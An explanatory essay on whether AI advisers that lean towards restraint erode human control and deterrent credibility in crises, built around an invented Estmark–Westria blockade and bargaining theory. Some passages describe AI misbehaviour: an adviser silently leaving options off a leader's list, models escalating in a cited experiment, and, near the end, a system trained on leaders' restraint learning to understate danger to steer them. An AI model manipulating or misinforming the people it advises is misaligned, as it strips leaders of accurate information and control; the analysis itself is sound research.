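# Conflict-Averse AI Advisers and Human Control of Escalation Decisions

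## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

A conflict-averse adviser is an AI system that recommends courses of action to a government in a crisis and leans towards those that avoid or reduce the use of force. It is one kind of decision-support system, which is software that gathers, sorts or ranks information and options for a human who decides. Governments may well refuse such an adviser, because a state with a reputation for restraint can expect others to press it harder. One proposed answer is to limit the AI to giving advice, so that a human decides whether to make a threat, carry it out or use force.

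### A blockade

In an invented case, two neighbouring states, Estmark and Westria, both claim a gas field off an island that Westria governs. Estmark's navy blocks all shipping to the island, and Estmark says it will withdraw the ships once Westria drops its claim. The island has food for three weeks. Westria's generals give their president two options. One is to send a supply convoy with an armed escort, and the other is to announce that Westria will sink a blockading ship unless the blockade ends by Friday. The president's AI adviser recommends keeping the convoy in port for four days and using the time to send Estmark a private offer to share the revenue from the field.

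The economist Thomas Schelling sorted threats by purpose in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence*. Deterrence uses a threat to prevent an action, and compellence, a word he coined, uses a threat to force one. If Westria warns that its escorts will return fire, it is trying to deter. It can then wait, ideally forever, and Estmark decides whether to fire first. The Friday ultimatum is meant to compel, which is harder to manage. Without a deadline, Estmark has no reason to act today rather than tomorrow, but if the deadline passes and Estmark hasn't complied, Westria has to act first. Both kinds of threat also need an assurance that Westria won't attack if Estmark complies, because otherwise Estmark gains nothing by complying.

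Estmark's blockade is also compellent, but in Schelling's view blockades avoid much of the difficulty. The harm from cutting off supplies builds slowly, so there is no single moment at which the blockading state might lose its nerve, and the other side has to make the next hard decision.

All of this depends on credibility, which is how likely the target of a threat thinks the threatener is to carry it out. Westria may have every ship it needs, but its threat will still fail if Estmark's government believes that nobody in Westria would risk a war over gas.

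The private offer makes sense only if there is some deal that both governments would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) showed that such a deal always exists under fairly mild assumptions. In his example, two players bargain over $100. Either can start a war, which costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 − 20 = $30 to each player. Neither should accept less than $30, but any split that gives each player between $31 and $69 leaves both better off than war would.

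In the general version, the whole stake is worth 1, *p* is the first state's chance of winning, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the two states' costs of fighting. War is worth *p* − *c*₁ to the first state and 1 − *p* − *c*₂ to the second, so both do better with any settlement that gives the first state a share between *p* − *c*₁ and *p* + *c*₂. That range is *c*₁ + *c*₂ wide, which is the two states' combined cost of fighting. Fearon assumes that neither state likes gambling with such stakes and that they can divide whatever is in dispute.

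War is in this sense a bargaining failure, an outcome that leaves all sides worse off than an agreement they could have reached. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses "conflict" just as broadly, to cover lawsuits and overfishing as well as wars.

Fearon gives most weight to two reasons why states fight anyway. The first is that states have private information about their strength and willingness to fight, and reasons to misrepresent it. Westria's president would claim to be ready for war whether or not it was true, and Estmark knows this. In the $100 game, if each player is sure of winning, each values war at $80 and no division satisfies both. The second is that states can't bind themselves to keep a deal. Estmark might accept half the gas field now and come back for the rest when its navy is larger, and no court could stop it. Fearon also allows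 that some stakes may be impossible to divide, though he doubts that this explains much, and Powell (2006) found that a bargaining range exists even then. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Jesse Clifton (2020) illustrates Powell's point with two countries that trust the same war simulator. They could run it once and give the disputed territory to the simulated winner. Each would have the same chance of getting the territory as in a real war, without the losses from fighting.

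A pause and a private channel let Westria's president look for a settlement both sides would accept without backing down in public. They do not remove the incentive to bluff, because governments can also lie in private.

### The objection

Fearon's numbers also show why a state might not want this adviser. Estmark stops short of demanding the entire gas field because it believes Westria would rather fight than accept less than $30 of the $100. If Estmark learns that Westria's decisions come from a system that will accept any settlement, it can demand the whole field.

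Schelling called it a paradox of deterrence that it does not always help to be, or to seem, fully rational and cool-headed. He interpreted the proposals of his day to give theatre commanders authority over nuclear weapons partly as a way to replace civilian hesitancy with military boldness, or at least to make it look that way to the enemy. Handing decisions to an AI with a known preference for restraint would do the opposite.

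The worry is somewhat relevant to policy. Pete Hegseth, who heads the US Department of War, has said, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, "We will not employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars." He was objecting to models that refuse military work, and his stated complaint was about ideology rather than bargaining. A model that helps plan a convoy and then recommends against sending it has not refused the work. Still, a department whose head takes this position will probably want to know whether its AI advisers lean toward or against escalation.

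The proposal's answer is to let the AI advise but not decide. Estmark then has to guess how willing a human president is to fight, much as it did before. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, already supports a version of this arrangement. In its *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, a commander in a nuclear crisis asks a model which of several strike options would most likely end the conflict and which would most likely bring a full-scale nuclear response. The answer is one input among others, and humans always choose the action. This model ranks strikes, so it is conflict-averse only in the narrow sense that it is meant to keep a war from growing.

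### Three things "conflict-averse" can mean

An adviser might be quick to concede. In the blockade, it would tell the president to drop the claim because gas is worth less than lives. The objection is to this kind of adviser, and it seems right.

Or it might be passive and recommend waiting whatever the circumstances. Waiting is sensible in some crises, but in the blockade it amounts to a slow concession, because the island is running out of food and each day of waiting helps Estmark.

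The proposal needs an adviser that looks for settlements that spare both sides the losses of fighting. The closest formal idea is Clifton's "peaceful bargaining strategy", a set of strategies, one for each player, that does not lead to destructive conflict and that rational agents prefer to a set that does. Such an adviser would still turn down an offer of $10 out of $100, and it might recommend a threat if that made a fair settlement more likely. But because the definition covers what both players do, an adviser to one government cannot bring about this result alone.

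An adviser can be conflict-averse in one sense but not another, as a real memo shows. In the World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?*, Alex de Waal describes asking Anthropic's model Claude to write as the US national security adviser on whether to join Israel in attacking Iran, using only public material dated up to 26 February 2026. The memo, which took about four minutes, gave a 10–15% chance of rapid political collapse in Iran, 40–50% of a prolonged regional war and 35–45% of a stalemate that strengthened the hardliners. It warned of severe and partly irreversible costs and urged the president to weigh the alternatives first. Those alternatives included covert sabotage and maximum-pressure sanctions, which are neither concessions nor waiting. However, one memo is weak evidence of a general tendency, and de Waal's prompt had asked for the risks.

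Outsiders may find it hard to tell the three kinds of adviser apart. If Estmark hears only that Westria's AI "recommends restraint", it may assume the AI is the kind that concedes, and test it.

### Bargaining failure between AI systems

*Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, an article from the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues that giving both governments settlement-seeking systems would not be enough to solve the problem. The Center is a research group concerned with conflict involving advanced AI. The article defines bargaining failure as each actor ending up much worse off than it could have been under a negotiated agreement. The definition explicitly includes "joint AI-human systems", so it covers a president with an AI adviser.

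On this account, good values are not enough. Both governments in the Cuban Missile Crisis would have regarded total nuclear war as a moral catastrophe, but they still came close to it. Skill is not enough either, for two reasons.

Many deals are usually acceptable, and each side prefers a different one. Suppose Estmark's system favours whatever division yields the most in total, while Westria's favours equal shares. Estmark makes a final offer, Westria's system rejects it as unfair, and war follows. Rejecting the offer can be reasonable, because a player that turns down unfair offers as a matter of policy is harder to exploit. A system might learn such a policy from its training or from human examples.

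The two systems may also start from different beliefs. If one believes a threat is credible and the other believes it is a bluff, the crisis can escalate even though both reason well from those beliefs. More capable systems do not avoid this problem by first agreeing on a common rule, because any rule favours someone, and choosing one is a bargaining problem of the same kind.

According to the article, the problem is likely to be worse between systems trained separately by different developers, as those of rival states would be. The argument is conceptual, illustrated with toy games, and includes no estimate of how often such failures would occur. For the proposal, the problem means that a conflict-averse adviser can still recommend an offer that the other side's adviser tells its leader to refuse.

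### Advisers and negotiating agents

Much of the writing on AI and bargaining is about systems that deal with the other side directly. Hammond and colleagues mention "advisors or negotiators" as possible future military uses. The difference matters here because Estmark could make one demand after another of a negotiating agent and learn from its offers its character and where it gives way. An adviser speaks privately to its own leader, so Estmark sees only what the president does, and the president may have ignored the advice.

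That privacy protects the threat, but it can also let good advice go unused. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in which 243 people, in groups of three, traded coloured chips whose value differed from player to player. Each person played three games, each with a different form of help from the same language model. An "Advisor" proposed trades that the player could accept or ignore, a "Coach" commented on the player's own proposals, and a "Delegate" traded on the player's behalf. More participants liked the Advisor best (44%) than the Delegate (19%), yet only access to the Delegate significantly raised the groups' total gains. The model's proposals were better than the players' own in every condition, but players with an Advisor or a Coach changed, overrode or ignored them and went back to ordinary human trades. The Delegate's proposals also raised the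 gains of players who were not using it by 21.6%.

Players in that game could not threaten each other, and the stakes were a few chips, far less than in a dispute over a gas field. Within those limits, the result supports the idea that people will accept AI more readily when they keep the decision. It also suggests that some of the benefit of the AI's advice is lost when a human makes the decision.

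### Six degrees of authority

"Only advising" can cover quite different arrangements. It helps to separate six degrees of authority that a government might give the system.

| Degree | In the blockade, the AI … | Does the proposal allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | estimates how long the island's food will last | Yes |
| Recommend | advises a pause and a private offer | Yes |
| Choose which options are shown | leaves the armed convoy off the president's list | Only if the president can see the full list |
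| Delay | holds back the president's order to sail for four days | No |
| Veto | blocks the Friday ultimatum altogether | No |
| Execute | orders the escorts to fire without asking the president | No |

Engineers more often use a ten-step scale of automation, which *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) adapts from Parasuraman and colleagues. At the lowest step, the computer offers no help. At the next four, it offers a complete set of alternatives, narrows them to a few, suggests one, and finally carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At the sixth step, the human has a limited time to veto before the machine acts, and at the top the machine ignores the human. A president has lost the final say by the sixth step, because the machine will act even if the president is asleep or on another call and never responds.

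The ten steps describe how far a machine may go in acting, and the only veto among them belongs to the human. With a system that leans towards restraint, the power to stop an action matters just as much as the power to take one. If Westria's AI could hold back or block an order, Estmark would have good reason to discount the president's threats, even though the AI could not fire a weapon. A pause that the adviser recommends and the president orders does not give Estmark that reason.

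Rules that give the president the final say do not easily cover the choice of which options to present. If an adviser leaves the convoy off the list, the president can choose from that list without breaking any such rule, and may never learn that the convoy was an option.

### The argument in five premises

Put as an argument, the proposal runs like this:

1. Engineers can build an adviser that reliably leans towards settlements which spare both sides the cost of fighting.
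2. Leaders gain from having its advice.
3. Their threats stay credible, because a human decides whether to carry them out.
4. States will therefore accept the adviser.
5. The human decision stays real in a crisis.

The claim that such an adviser can be built would be false if training produced a system that merely concedes or waits, or one whose restraint failed under pressure. Hammond and colleagues point to a 2024 experiment in which all five off-the-shelf models tested escalated in some form, although those models are now old. Forecasting is a separate obstacle. Software can calculate where a missile will land, but *AI for Military Decision Making*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, cautions that predictions about human interactions lack accurate models and directly observed data. Predicting how Estmark will respond to a private offer would face the same problem.

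Whether leaders benefit from the advice depends on what it replaces. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) suggests that an AI assistant could question a leader's assumptions and break up groupthink, even if leaders in a crisis would be reluctant to hand over the final decision. In Erskine's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, a collection of policy briefs, Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes argue that AI might help leaders notice when an adversary is acting out of fear, and when their own moves have fed that fear. Leaders don't benefit if the adviser's slant against conflict hides things they need to know, if they stop listening because they can guess its answer, or if consulting it takes more time than it is worth. The Carnegie Endowment warns that slower decisions could leave a country behind its adversary.

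The premise about credibility is false if opponents judge a threat by the AI adviser rather than by the leader. A state can strengthen a threat by making itself unable to back down, and a human with the final say and a cautious adviser is in nearly the opposite position. The premise is also in tension with the one before it. The adviser has to persuade the president often enough to prevent some wars, while Estmark has to believe that it will not persuade the president when the time comes to carry out a threat.

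States might refuse even if all of that held. A government may not believe the argument, or may want AI for a different purpose. Hammond and colleagues note that the selfish incentives behind a conflict can also lead actors to adopt AI to gain an advantage over their competitors. A ministry seeking such an advantage may not choose an adviser that finds fair settlements.

The last premise concerns the Thursday night, twelve hours before the deadline. It would be false if the president had come to approve whatever the system recommended. Automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output without enough checking or missing what the machine did not flag, could cause this. It is one of the four complications around which Erskine's collection is built. Lack of time could have the same effect on a president with no such bias. So could drift, a gradual shift of real authority from humans to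 the system over many smaller crises in which its advice turned out well. In all three cases, the president would still hold formal authority, the right to decide, and a human would still sign the order.

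## Whether threats stay credible when the AI only advises

A president with the final say can back down, and *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) explains why that freedom weakens a threat. Westria's threats would have this weakness even without an AI. The adviser might add to it by pushing the president toward backing down, and Estmark knows that the adviser leans that way.

### Commitment, and threats that leave something to chance

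Carrying out a threat usually hurts both sides. If Estmark ignores the Friday ultimatum, sinking one of its ships would start a war that Westria wanted to avoid, and Estmark can work this out in advance. Westria can make its threat credible through commitment, which means arranging things so that it would have to act or would lose a great deal by not acting. It should therefore say that it will act, because saying that it "may" is, in Schelling's words, "to confess that one has kept the power of decision".

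A government can commit itself by bargaining through an agent. It can give an envoy instructions that the envoy visibly cannot change, or it can use an agent with its own reasons to be firm. A car insurer's threat to sue is more convincing than a private driver's, because the insurer has a reputation to protect in future claims. An AI system with fixed orders to fire would be such an agent. An AI that only advises binds nobody, so it can't strengthen a threat in this way, but it can't commit Westria to surrender either.

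Commitment can also prevent a deal if both sides commit. Schelling imagines a culture in which the words "cross my heart" make an offer final. Whoever says them first wins, but if two people bargain by letter, each may sign a final offer before the other's arrives, making a deal impossible. The Center on Long-Term Risk sees the same danger for AI systems that can bind their successors. Two of them might each lock in a demand for 60% of a disputed resource before either has checked what the other did. A president who has the final say can still back down from such a demand.

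A state can also make a threat credible through what Schelling called the threat that leaves something to chance. If someone in a rowing boat threatens to tip it over and drown both passengers, the other passenger won't believe it. Rocking the boat is more persuasive, because it might then tip over even if nobody wants it to. Similarly, a convoy that sails close to the blockading ships creates a risk of a collision or a panicked shot that neither government fully controls. Such threats can also be smaller than a threat of certain war. If a state threatens a one-in-twenty chance of all-out war and fails to deter its opponent, it still has a 95% chance of avoiding that war.

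Some of the chance comes from how governments make decisions. In Schelling's view, even a government of cool-headed leaders decides imperfectly, because the outcome of a crisis may depend on who is present, which studies are finished and how forcefully particular advisers speak. A conflict-averse AI would be one of those advisers, available at every meeting. If it always leaned the same way, Westria's response would be easier to predict. That would help avoid accidents, but it would also remove some of the uncertainty that makes Estmark careful.

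### Tied hands and sunk costs

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal that leaders can use to show resolve. Leaders tie their hands by creating a penalty for backing down later, typically voters' anger at a broken promise. They sink costs by paying up front, for example to mobilise troops.

To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose war is worth −8 to Westria's president and backing down is worth −5, so the president would back down. A public vow to fight makes backing down politically damaging, lowering its value by 4 to −9, and the president would fight. If the president instead spends 4 on mobilising the fleet, war is worth −12 and backing down −9, so the president would still back down. The spending persuades Estmark only if it is more than a president who did not mean to fight would be willing to spend.

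In Fearon's model, leaders do not bluff with either kind of signal when each side responds as well as it can to the other. Tying hands gives leaders better results on average but brings a greater risk of war. The political scientist Slantchev later argued that military moves send both kinds of signal at once, since moving a fleet costs money whatever happens and also makes backing down less attractive.

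An adviser has no effect on sunk costs, but it might make a public vow easier to break. As Schelling observed, a negotiator who wants to concede needs an excuse, and "the best analysis available told us to wait" is a fairly good one. If publishing the AI's recommendation cut the political penalty for breaking a vow from 4 to 2, backing down would be worth −7, which is better than war at −8, so the vow would no longer commit the government to fight. A government that relies on public vows therefore has a reason to keep the advice confidential.

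It is not clear how much states rely on commitments that tie their hands. In *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, Reiter (2025) argues that states do not routinely make them, contrary to the conventional view. Leaders fear being dragged into the wrong war, so they prefer to keep their options open and to sink costs when they need to show resolve. By his account, every alliance treaty since 1945 contains language flexible enough to let a signatory stay out of a war. He also finds that states do not try to gain credibility by giving computers the power to start a war, and he counts the Soviet Perimeter system as no exception. If this is right, a president who keeps the final say gives up little that past presidents have used, and the fair comparison for the proposal is an ordinary human leader rather than a doomsday machine. However, Reiter's argument doesn't cover a leader who keeps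 their options open but is known to lean one way.

### Why an adversary would judge the leader

The argument for the proposal is that Estmark should study the president, because the AI cannot start or stop a fight. Estmark would look at what the president did in earlier crises, what harm a defeat would do at home, and how much the island matters.

Research on reputation offers some support for this. In *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*, Renshon, Dafoe and Huth proposed that a reputation for resolve attaches most to whoever has the most influence over the decision. They tested this in two survey experiments, one about an abstract conflict between countries A and B and the other about a detailed crisis between the United States and Iran. Respondents expected a country to stand firm if it had stood firm before, even under a different leader. They expected this more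 strongly if the same leader was still in office, and the difference was larger when the leader had more influence over foreign policy.

The same theory also supports an objection. If reputation attaches to whoever influences the decision, Estmark should study the AI instead of the president once the AI shapes that decision. Renshon and colleagues also found that the leader's effect was only about half as large as the country's, which includes the effect of its institutions and habits. A model that served successive presidents would be rather like an institution, and an election would not erase its reputation for restraint as it might a president's.

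### How much influence a threat can bear

A worked example shows where the trouble starts. Suppose Estmark is considering landing troops on the island. It gains 10 if Westria lets the landing succeed, loses 30 if Westria fights, and gets 0 if it stays at home. Let *q* be the chance that Westria fights. Landing is then worth

10(1 − *q*) − 30*q* = 10 − 40*q*

to Estmark, which is zero when *q* is 0.25. A chance of at least 25% is therefore enough to deter the landing. Westria's president alone would fight with probability 0.40, so landing is worth −6 and Estmark stays at home.

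The president now gets an adviser that always urges restraint. A president who would otherwise have fought follows this advice with probability *w*, so the chance of a fight falls to 0.40(1 − *w*).

| Chance that the president follows the advice (*w*) | Chance that Westria fights | Value of landing to Estmark |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | −6 |
| 0.20 | 0.32 | −2.8 |
| 0.375 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | +2 |
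| 1 | 0 | +10 |

Deterrence fails once *w* exceeds 0.375. An adviser that the president ignores has no effect, but if the president always follows the advice, the threat no longer deters the landing, even though the president keeps the formal right to decide in every row of the table. That right keeps the threat credible only to the extent that the president is willing to overrule the adviser.

Between those extremes, the more inclined a leader is to fight without the adviser, the more often that leader can follow its advice for restraint and still deter Estmark. A president who would fight with probability 0.80 could follow it 68.75% of the time, while one who would fight with probability 0.26 could follow it less than 4% of the time. But the leaders most inclined to fight may also be the least inclined to listen to the adviser.

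The room for restraint is less useful than it looks. As long as deterrence holds, Estmark never lands, so the adviser has no response to talk the president out of. Its restraint helps only when Estmark has misjudged the president or a false report has reached the capital.

Westria could also try to regain its lost credibility by raising the risk of an accidental fight, since Estmark cares about the chance of a fight however it begins. If *w* is 0.50, the president fights deliberately with probability 0.20. Suppose Westria stations ships so close to the landing beaches that, when the president holds back, shooting still breaks out by accident 6.25% of the time. The total chance of a fight is then 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.0625 = 0.25, and landing again gains Estmark nothing. Schelling compared this tactic to rocking a boat. It would be odd for Westria to run this risk after adopting a cautious adviser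 in order to avoid war.

### Advice that depends on the evidence

An adviser that always urges caution is the easiest kind to exploit, but developers could instead build one that urges restraint only when the evidence of an attack is weak. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, did roughly this in 1983 when he judged a warning of American missiles to be a computer error and did not report it up the chain of command.

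Let *a* be the chance that this adviser mistakes a real attack for a doubtful one and urges restraint. The chance that Westria fights after a real landing is now 0.40(1 − *aw*), and deterrence holds as long as *aw* is no more than 0.375. If the adviser makes this mistake one time in ten, Westria will still fight with probability 0.36 even if the president always follows its advice. This is a considerable improvement, because the adviser can strongly influence how the president responds to false alarms while having very little effect on the response to real attacks.

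But Estmark can affect how strong the evidence looks. It could land men without insignia, call them fishermen, or take the island one harbour at a time. If such a landing fools the adviser 60% of the time and the president always follows its advice, Westria fights with probability 0.16 and landing is worth 3.6 to Estmark. The rule protects against open attack but encourages a determined adversary to disguise its attack. The design therefore depends on how well the system performs when someone is trying to deceive it, and its accuracy in ordinary false alarms is little evidence of that.

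A second limit is that this adviser urges restraint only when the evidence is weak. That guards against war by mistake, but Fearon's bargaining failures can also occur when everyone can see what is happening. In the blockade, nobody doubts that Estmark's ships are there or that the two governments disagree about gas, so this adviser would not argue for the private offer.

### Keeping the adviser's influence secret

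Another way to keep the threat credible would be to hide how much the president listens to the AI. Estmark then has to guess *w*, and it decides based on the average of its guesses. If the true figure is 0.50 but Estmark thinks 0.10 and 0.50 are equally likely, it acts on an average of 0.30, puts the probability of a fight at 0.28, and does not attack.

Secrecy can just as easily weaken deterrence. Suppose the president follows the AI only 10% of the time but Estmark believes the figure is 50%. Estmark lands and faces a president who will fight with probability 0.36. Westria can't easily correct the mistake, because it would claim that its president ignores the AI whether or not that was true. This is Fearon's problem of private information again, since Westria has an incentive to misrepresent the AI's influence.

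Rivals would also try to find out about a state's AI. *Algorithmic Stability* reports crisis games that CSIS, a Washington think tank, ran in 2023 with 29 players who each had at least ten years' experience in national security. They played a nuclear-armed state defending an ally against a nuclear-armed rival. One group had an intelligence estimate of the rival's AI capabilities, while the other knew only that the rival had some. The groups did not differ significantly on most measures, including the overall severity of their first response and their estimates of nuclear risk. But when the rival launched widespread conventional strikes in the last round, the group without the estimate hit back harder. CSIS concluded that finding out the extent of a rival's AI would become a priority for intelligence services.

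The games involved few players. They varied what players knew about AI across a whole military and did not cover advisers that lean one way. Players in the group with the estimate generally treated the crisis as a contest between human leaders, which fits the case for the proposal. The other group responded more harshly, which suggests that if Westria hid its adviser to protect its threats, Estmark might prepare for something worse.

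The adviser may be impossible to hide. If it runs on a model that anyone can buy or download, Estmark can describe a landing to its own copy a thousand times, varying the details, and record when the copy recommends restraint. Estmark could then estimate *a* for each kind of landing and choose the kind for which the copy most often recommends restraint. If the copy did so in 90% of runs, Estmark would gain from landing as long as it thought the president followed the advice more than about 42% of the time.

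Estmark could not learn everything from the copy. It lacks the secret intelligence that Westria feeds to its system, it doesn't know what private instructions or further training Westria has added, and querying a model won't show how often a president overrules it. A public copy could even help Westria. If the copy almost never urged restraint after an open attack, Estmark would learn that an open attack was a bad idea, however much or little the president trusted the AI.

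Westria would still have to show that the copy matched the system in its command centre. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) discusses a similar difficulty for states that claim to have automated their nuclear weapons. Such a state has an incentive to bluff, and it is very unlikely to share its source code because an enemy might find a weakness in it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that public statements by leaders and intelligence from human sources or intercepts could make a claim more believable. The same would apply to a government that wanted others to believe its adviser was firm.

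### The experiment on automated threats

The closest experimental evidence on how much credibility threats lose under human control comes from Schwartz and Horowitz's *Delegating Destruction* (2026). Following Schelling, they argue that a computer will not hold back from a suicidal nuclear launch unless someone programs it to, so a leader who hands it the launch decision is more firmly committed to the threat than any vow could make them.

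Their scenario is set in 2030. Russia, still under Vladimir Putin, has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon against targets in the UK and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. One version of the scenario told respondents that Putin would make the final decision. In the other, a computer would make it, and Russia's AI systems would launch automatically if early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence confirmed that Putin had given the order, and in the automated version also that the system was on.

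In Study 1, conducted in September 2023, 800 UK citizens each read about either an automated or a human-controlled threat. Those who read about the automated threat put the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon 12.3 percentage points higher than the other group did, and the risk of an accidental launch over 13 points higher. They were also less willing to cross Putin's red line; 20% strongly opposed doing so, compared with 10.9% of the other group.

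The wording in that study was strong, since a real automated system might include an override. For Study 2, with about 1,060 citizens in February 2024, Schwartz and Horowitz removed the sentences about who would make the final decision. The difference in credibility remained, but the difference in willingness to back down, though in the same direction, was no longer statistically significant.

Study 3 tested the milder wording on 117 UK Members of Parliament in October 2024. Because the sample was small, each MP answered questions about both versions, in random order. The MPs were about nine points less likely to support crossing the red line when the threat was automated. But they estimated the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39% in both cases, and their ratings of the risk of an accident did not differ significantly.

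Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations for why the automated threat worked better without being more believable. MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for the automated system, because it is new and nobody can reason with a computer, and great uncertainty about a nuclear attack is a reason not to risk one. Or they may have thought it would be easier to justify backing down to the public if they could blame an unprecedented machine. The study tested neither explanation. The second resembles the excuse that an AI adviser might give Westria's president, except that in the study the machine belongs to the other side.

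The results suggest that a leader who keeps control of the decision loses some bargaining leverage, because an automatic system would create extra fear. Some governments might find that loss too great, though its size is uncertain. Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects meaningful but modest, and many respondents did not change their views at all. Most states have good reason to accept the loss, since avoiding it would mean building a machine to launch nuclear weapons, and in the scenario the leverage belongs to an invader.

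The study's main limitation for the proposal is that it tested automated launch, not advice. Neither version of the scenario included an adviser, and the automated system was the opposite of conflict-averse. A direct test would keep a human leader in charge in every version and vary whether the leader has an AI adviser, which way the adviser leans and how often the leader follows it. Based on the worked example, credibility would fall as the leader follows the adviser more often. The MPs' answers are a reason to be cautious about that prediction, because their willingness to cross the line changed while their estimate of the risk stayed the same.

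### Safe Pareto improvements

The restraint discussed so far weakens threats because it lowers the chance of fighting. Another form of conflict aversion leaves each side's demands alone but tries to make failed bargaining less destructive. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how parties bargain that leaves nobody worse off and at least one party better off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used.

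The simulated war in Clifton's example can serve this purpose. In the version the Center on Long-Term Risk describes, both sides bargain as they would have anyway and turn to the simulation only if talks fail. Neither side has to lower its demands, and they do not need to agree on what a fair division would be.

Reducing the losses from war is safe only if the other outcomes change as well, so that the incentives stay in proportion. In the landing example, if Estmark's loss is halved from 30 to 15 and nothing else changes, the chance of a fight needed to deter Estmark rises from 25% to 40%. The chance that Westria's president would fight is also 40%, which would leave no margin.

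*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) works through an example based on Chicken, the game in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve. The second player has a third option, to concede, which would give the first player 8 and the second player 0. The second player never concedes, because swerving always gives that player a higher payoff. Under the agreement, the players choose "dare" or "swerve" as before, but only in writing. Binding commitments then determine what they actually do and who pays whom.

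| What the players pick | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the first player picks "dare" and the second "swerve", the second player actually concedes, and the first hands over 3 of the 8. If both pick "dare", a lottery has them crash with probability 5/12 and both swerve otherwise, for an average payoff of −2 each.

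Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the differences between a player's options are all halved. Both in the original game and under the agreement, daring is the better choice only if the other player dares less than one time in six. The players therefore have no new reason to be bolder or more timid, and both do at least as well in every row. This assumes that people would play the two games in the same way, which is plausible for careful reasoners but less certain for frightened governments.

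If an adviser recommended such an agreement, Estmark would learn nothing from the recommendation about whether Westria gives way under pressure. A state has less reason to refuse an adviser that is conflict-averse in this way than one that simply urges it to hold back.

Surrogate goals apply the same idea to threats. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, imagine that Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements against Bob's business unless he leaves a market. Bob instructs his AI bargaining agent to care just as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. Her chance of getting her way is the same, but if the threat fails and she carries it out, Bob is unharmed. The scheme works only if Alice believes that the agent cares equally about both outcomes.

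The researchers tried to build this behaviour into language models and tested it on 101 scenarios. Two methods worked much better than simply telling the model to adopt the surrogate goal. One was to fine-tune the model (train it further on examples). The other was to have it detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the ordinary threat and respond to the translation in a fresh context, where nothing showed that the original threat was harmless. The separation matters because a model with that information may be less likely to give in.

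A human president has the same problem and cannot be given a fresh context. If Westria's president keeps the final say and knows that the threatened loss is a fiction, Estmark has little reason to think the president will fear it. Surrogate goals suit an agent that decides on someone's behalf, but the proposal does not let the AI decide. Simulated war and agreements like the one in Chicken fit the proposal better, because a president can accept them on an adviser's recommendation.

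The president would also need reasons to sign. Protection against the worst outcome may encourage the other side to demand more, much as insurance can encourage carelessness. To guard against this, a party can take part only if its counterpart would have made the same demands without the agreement. The two sides might also insist on different safe improvements, which would recreate the original dispute. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies parties that bargain through computer programs and replace a failed bargain with an outcome better for both. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, the paper identifies conditions under which each party would choose to take part, but these include being able to verify how the other's program would have acted in different circumstances.

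Estmark can in principle inspect a program that way, but it cannot check what Westria's president would have demanded without an agreement. No court will hold either government to the result of a simulated war.

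## Whether leaders gain from an adviser that leans towards restraint

A president who knows that an adviser leans towards restraint can guess most of its recommendations before asking. Its advice can still be useful, depending on how the slant works and what the president would have done without that advice.

### How much a slanted adviser can convey

The standard model of slanted advice comes from economics. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied a well-informed sender who reports to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. They found that when the two want somewhat different things, the sender divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the truth. Under some further assumptions, the receiver gains more from the report the closer their aims are.

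Suppose, for example, that the danger from Estmark is between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the adviser knows it. The president wants a response exactly as strong as the danger, while the adviser wants it 0.1 weaker. If the president believed the adviser's reports, the adviser would report 0.5 when the danger was 0.6. A president who realized this would add the 0.1 back, the adviser would then understate the danger by more, and soon the president could no longer work out the exact danger from the reports.

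A less precise report can still be credible. The adviser says "low" when the danger is below 0.7 and "high" when it is above, and the president responds at the middle of each range, with 0.35 or 0.85. When the danger is exactly 0.7, the adviser prefers a response of 0.6, which is equally far from 0.35 and 0.85, so it has no reason to misreport. If the gap between their aims were 0.05, the adviser could use three categories. If the gap were 0.25 or more, its reports would give the president no information.

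In this example, "high" from a dovish adviser is more informative than "low", because "high" places the danger in the top 30% of the range, while "low" covers more than two-thirds of it.

The model assumes an adviser that chooses its words to steer the leader, and an AI system's slant may not work that way. If the system always reports the danger as 0.1 lower than it is, whatever the leader does with the report, the leader can add 0.1 and lose nothing. The problem returns if the system has learned to anticipate the leader's reaction. Developers could cause this by accident if they rewarded the system in training whenever the leader held fire, because the system could then earn more reward by understating the danger.

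### Advice that goes against the adviser's bias

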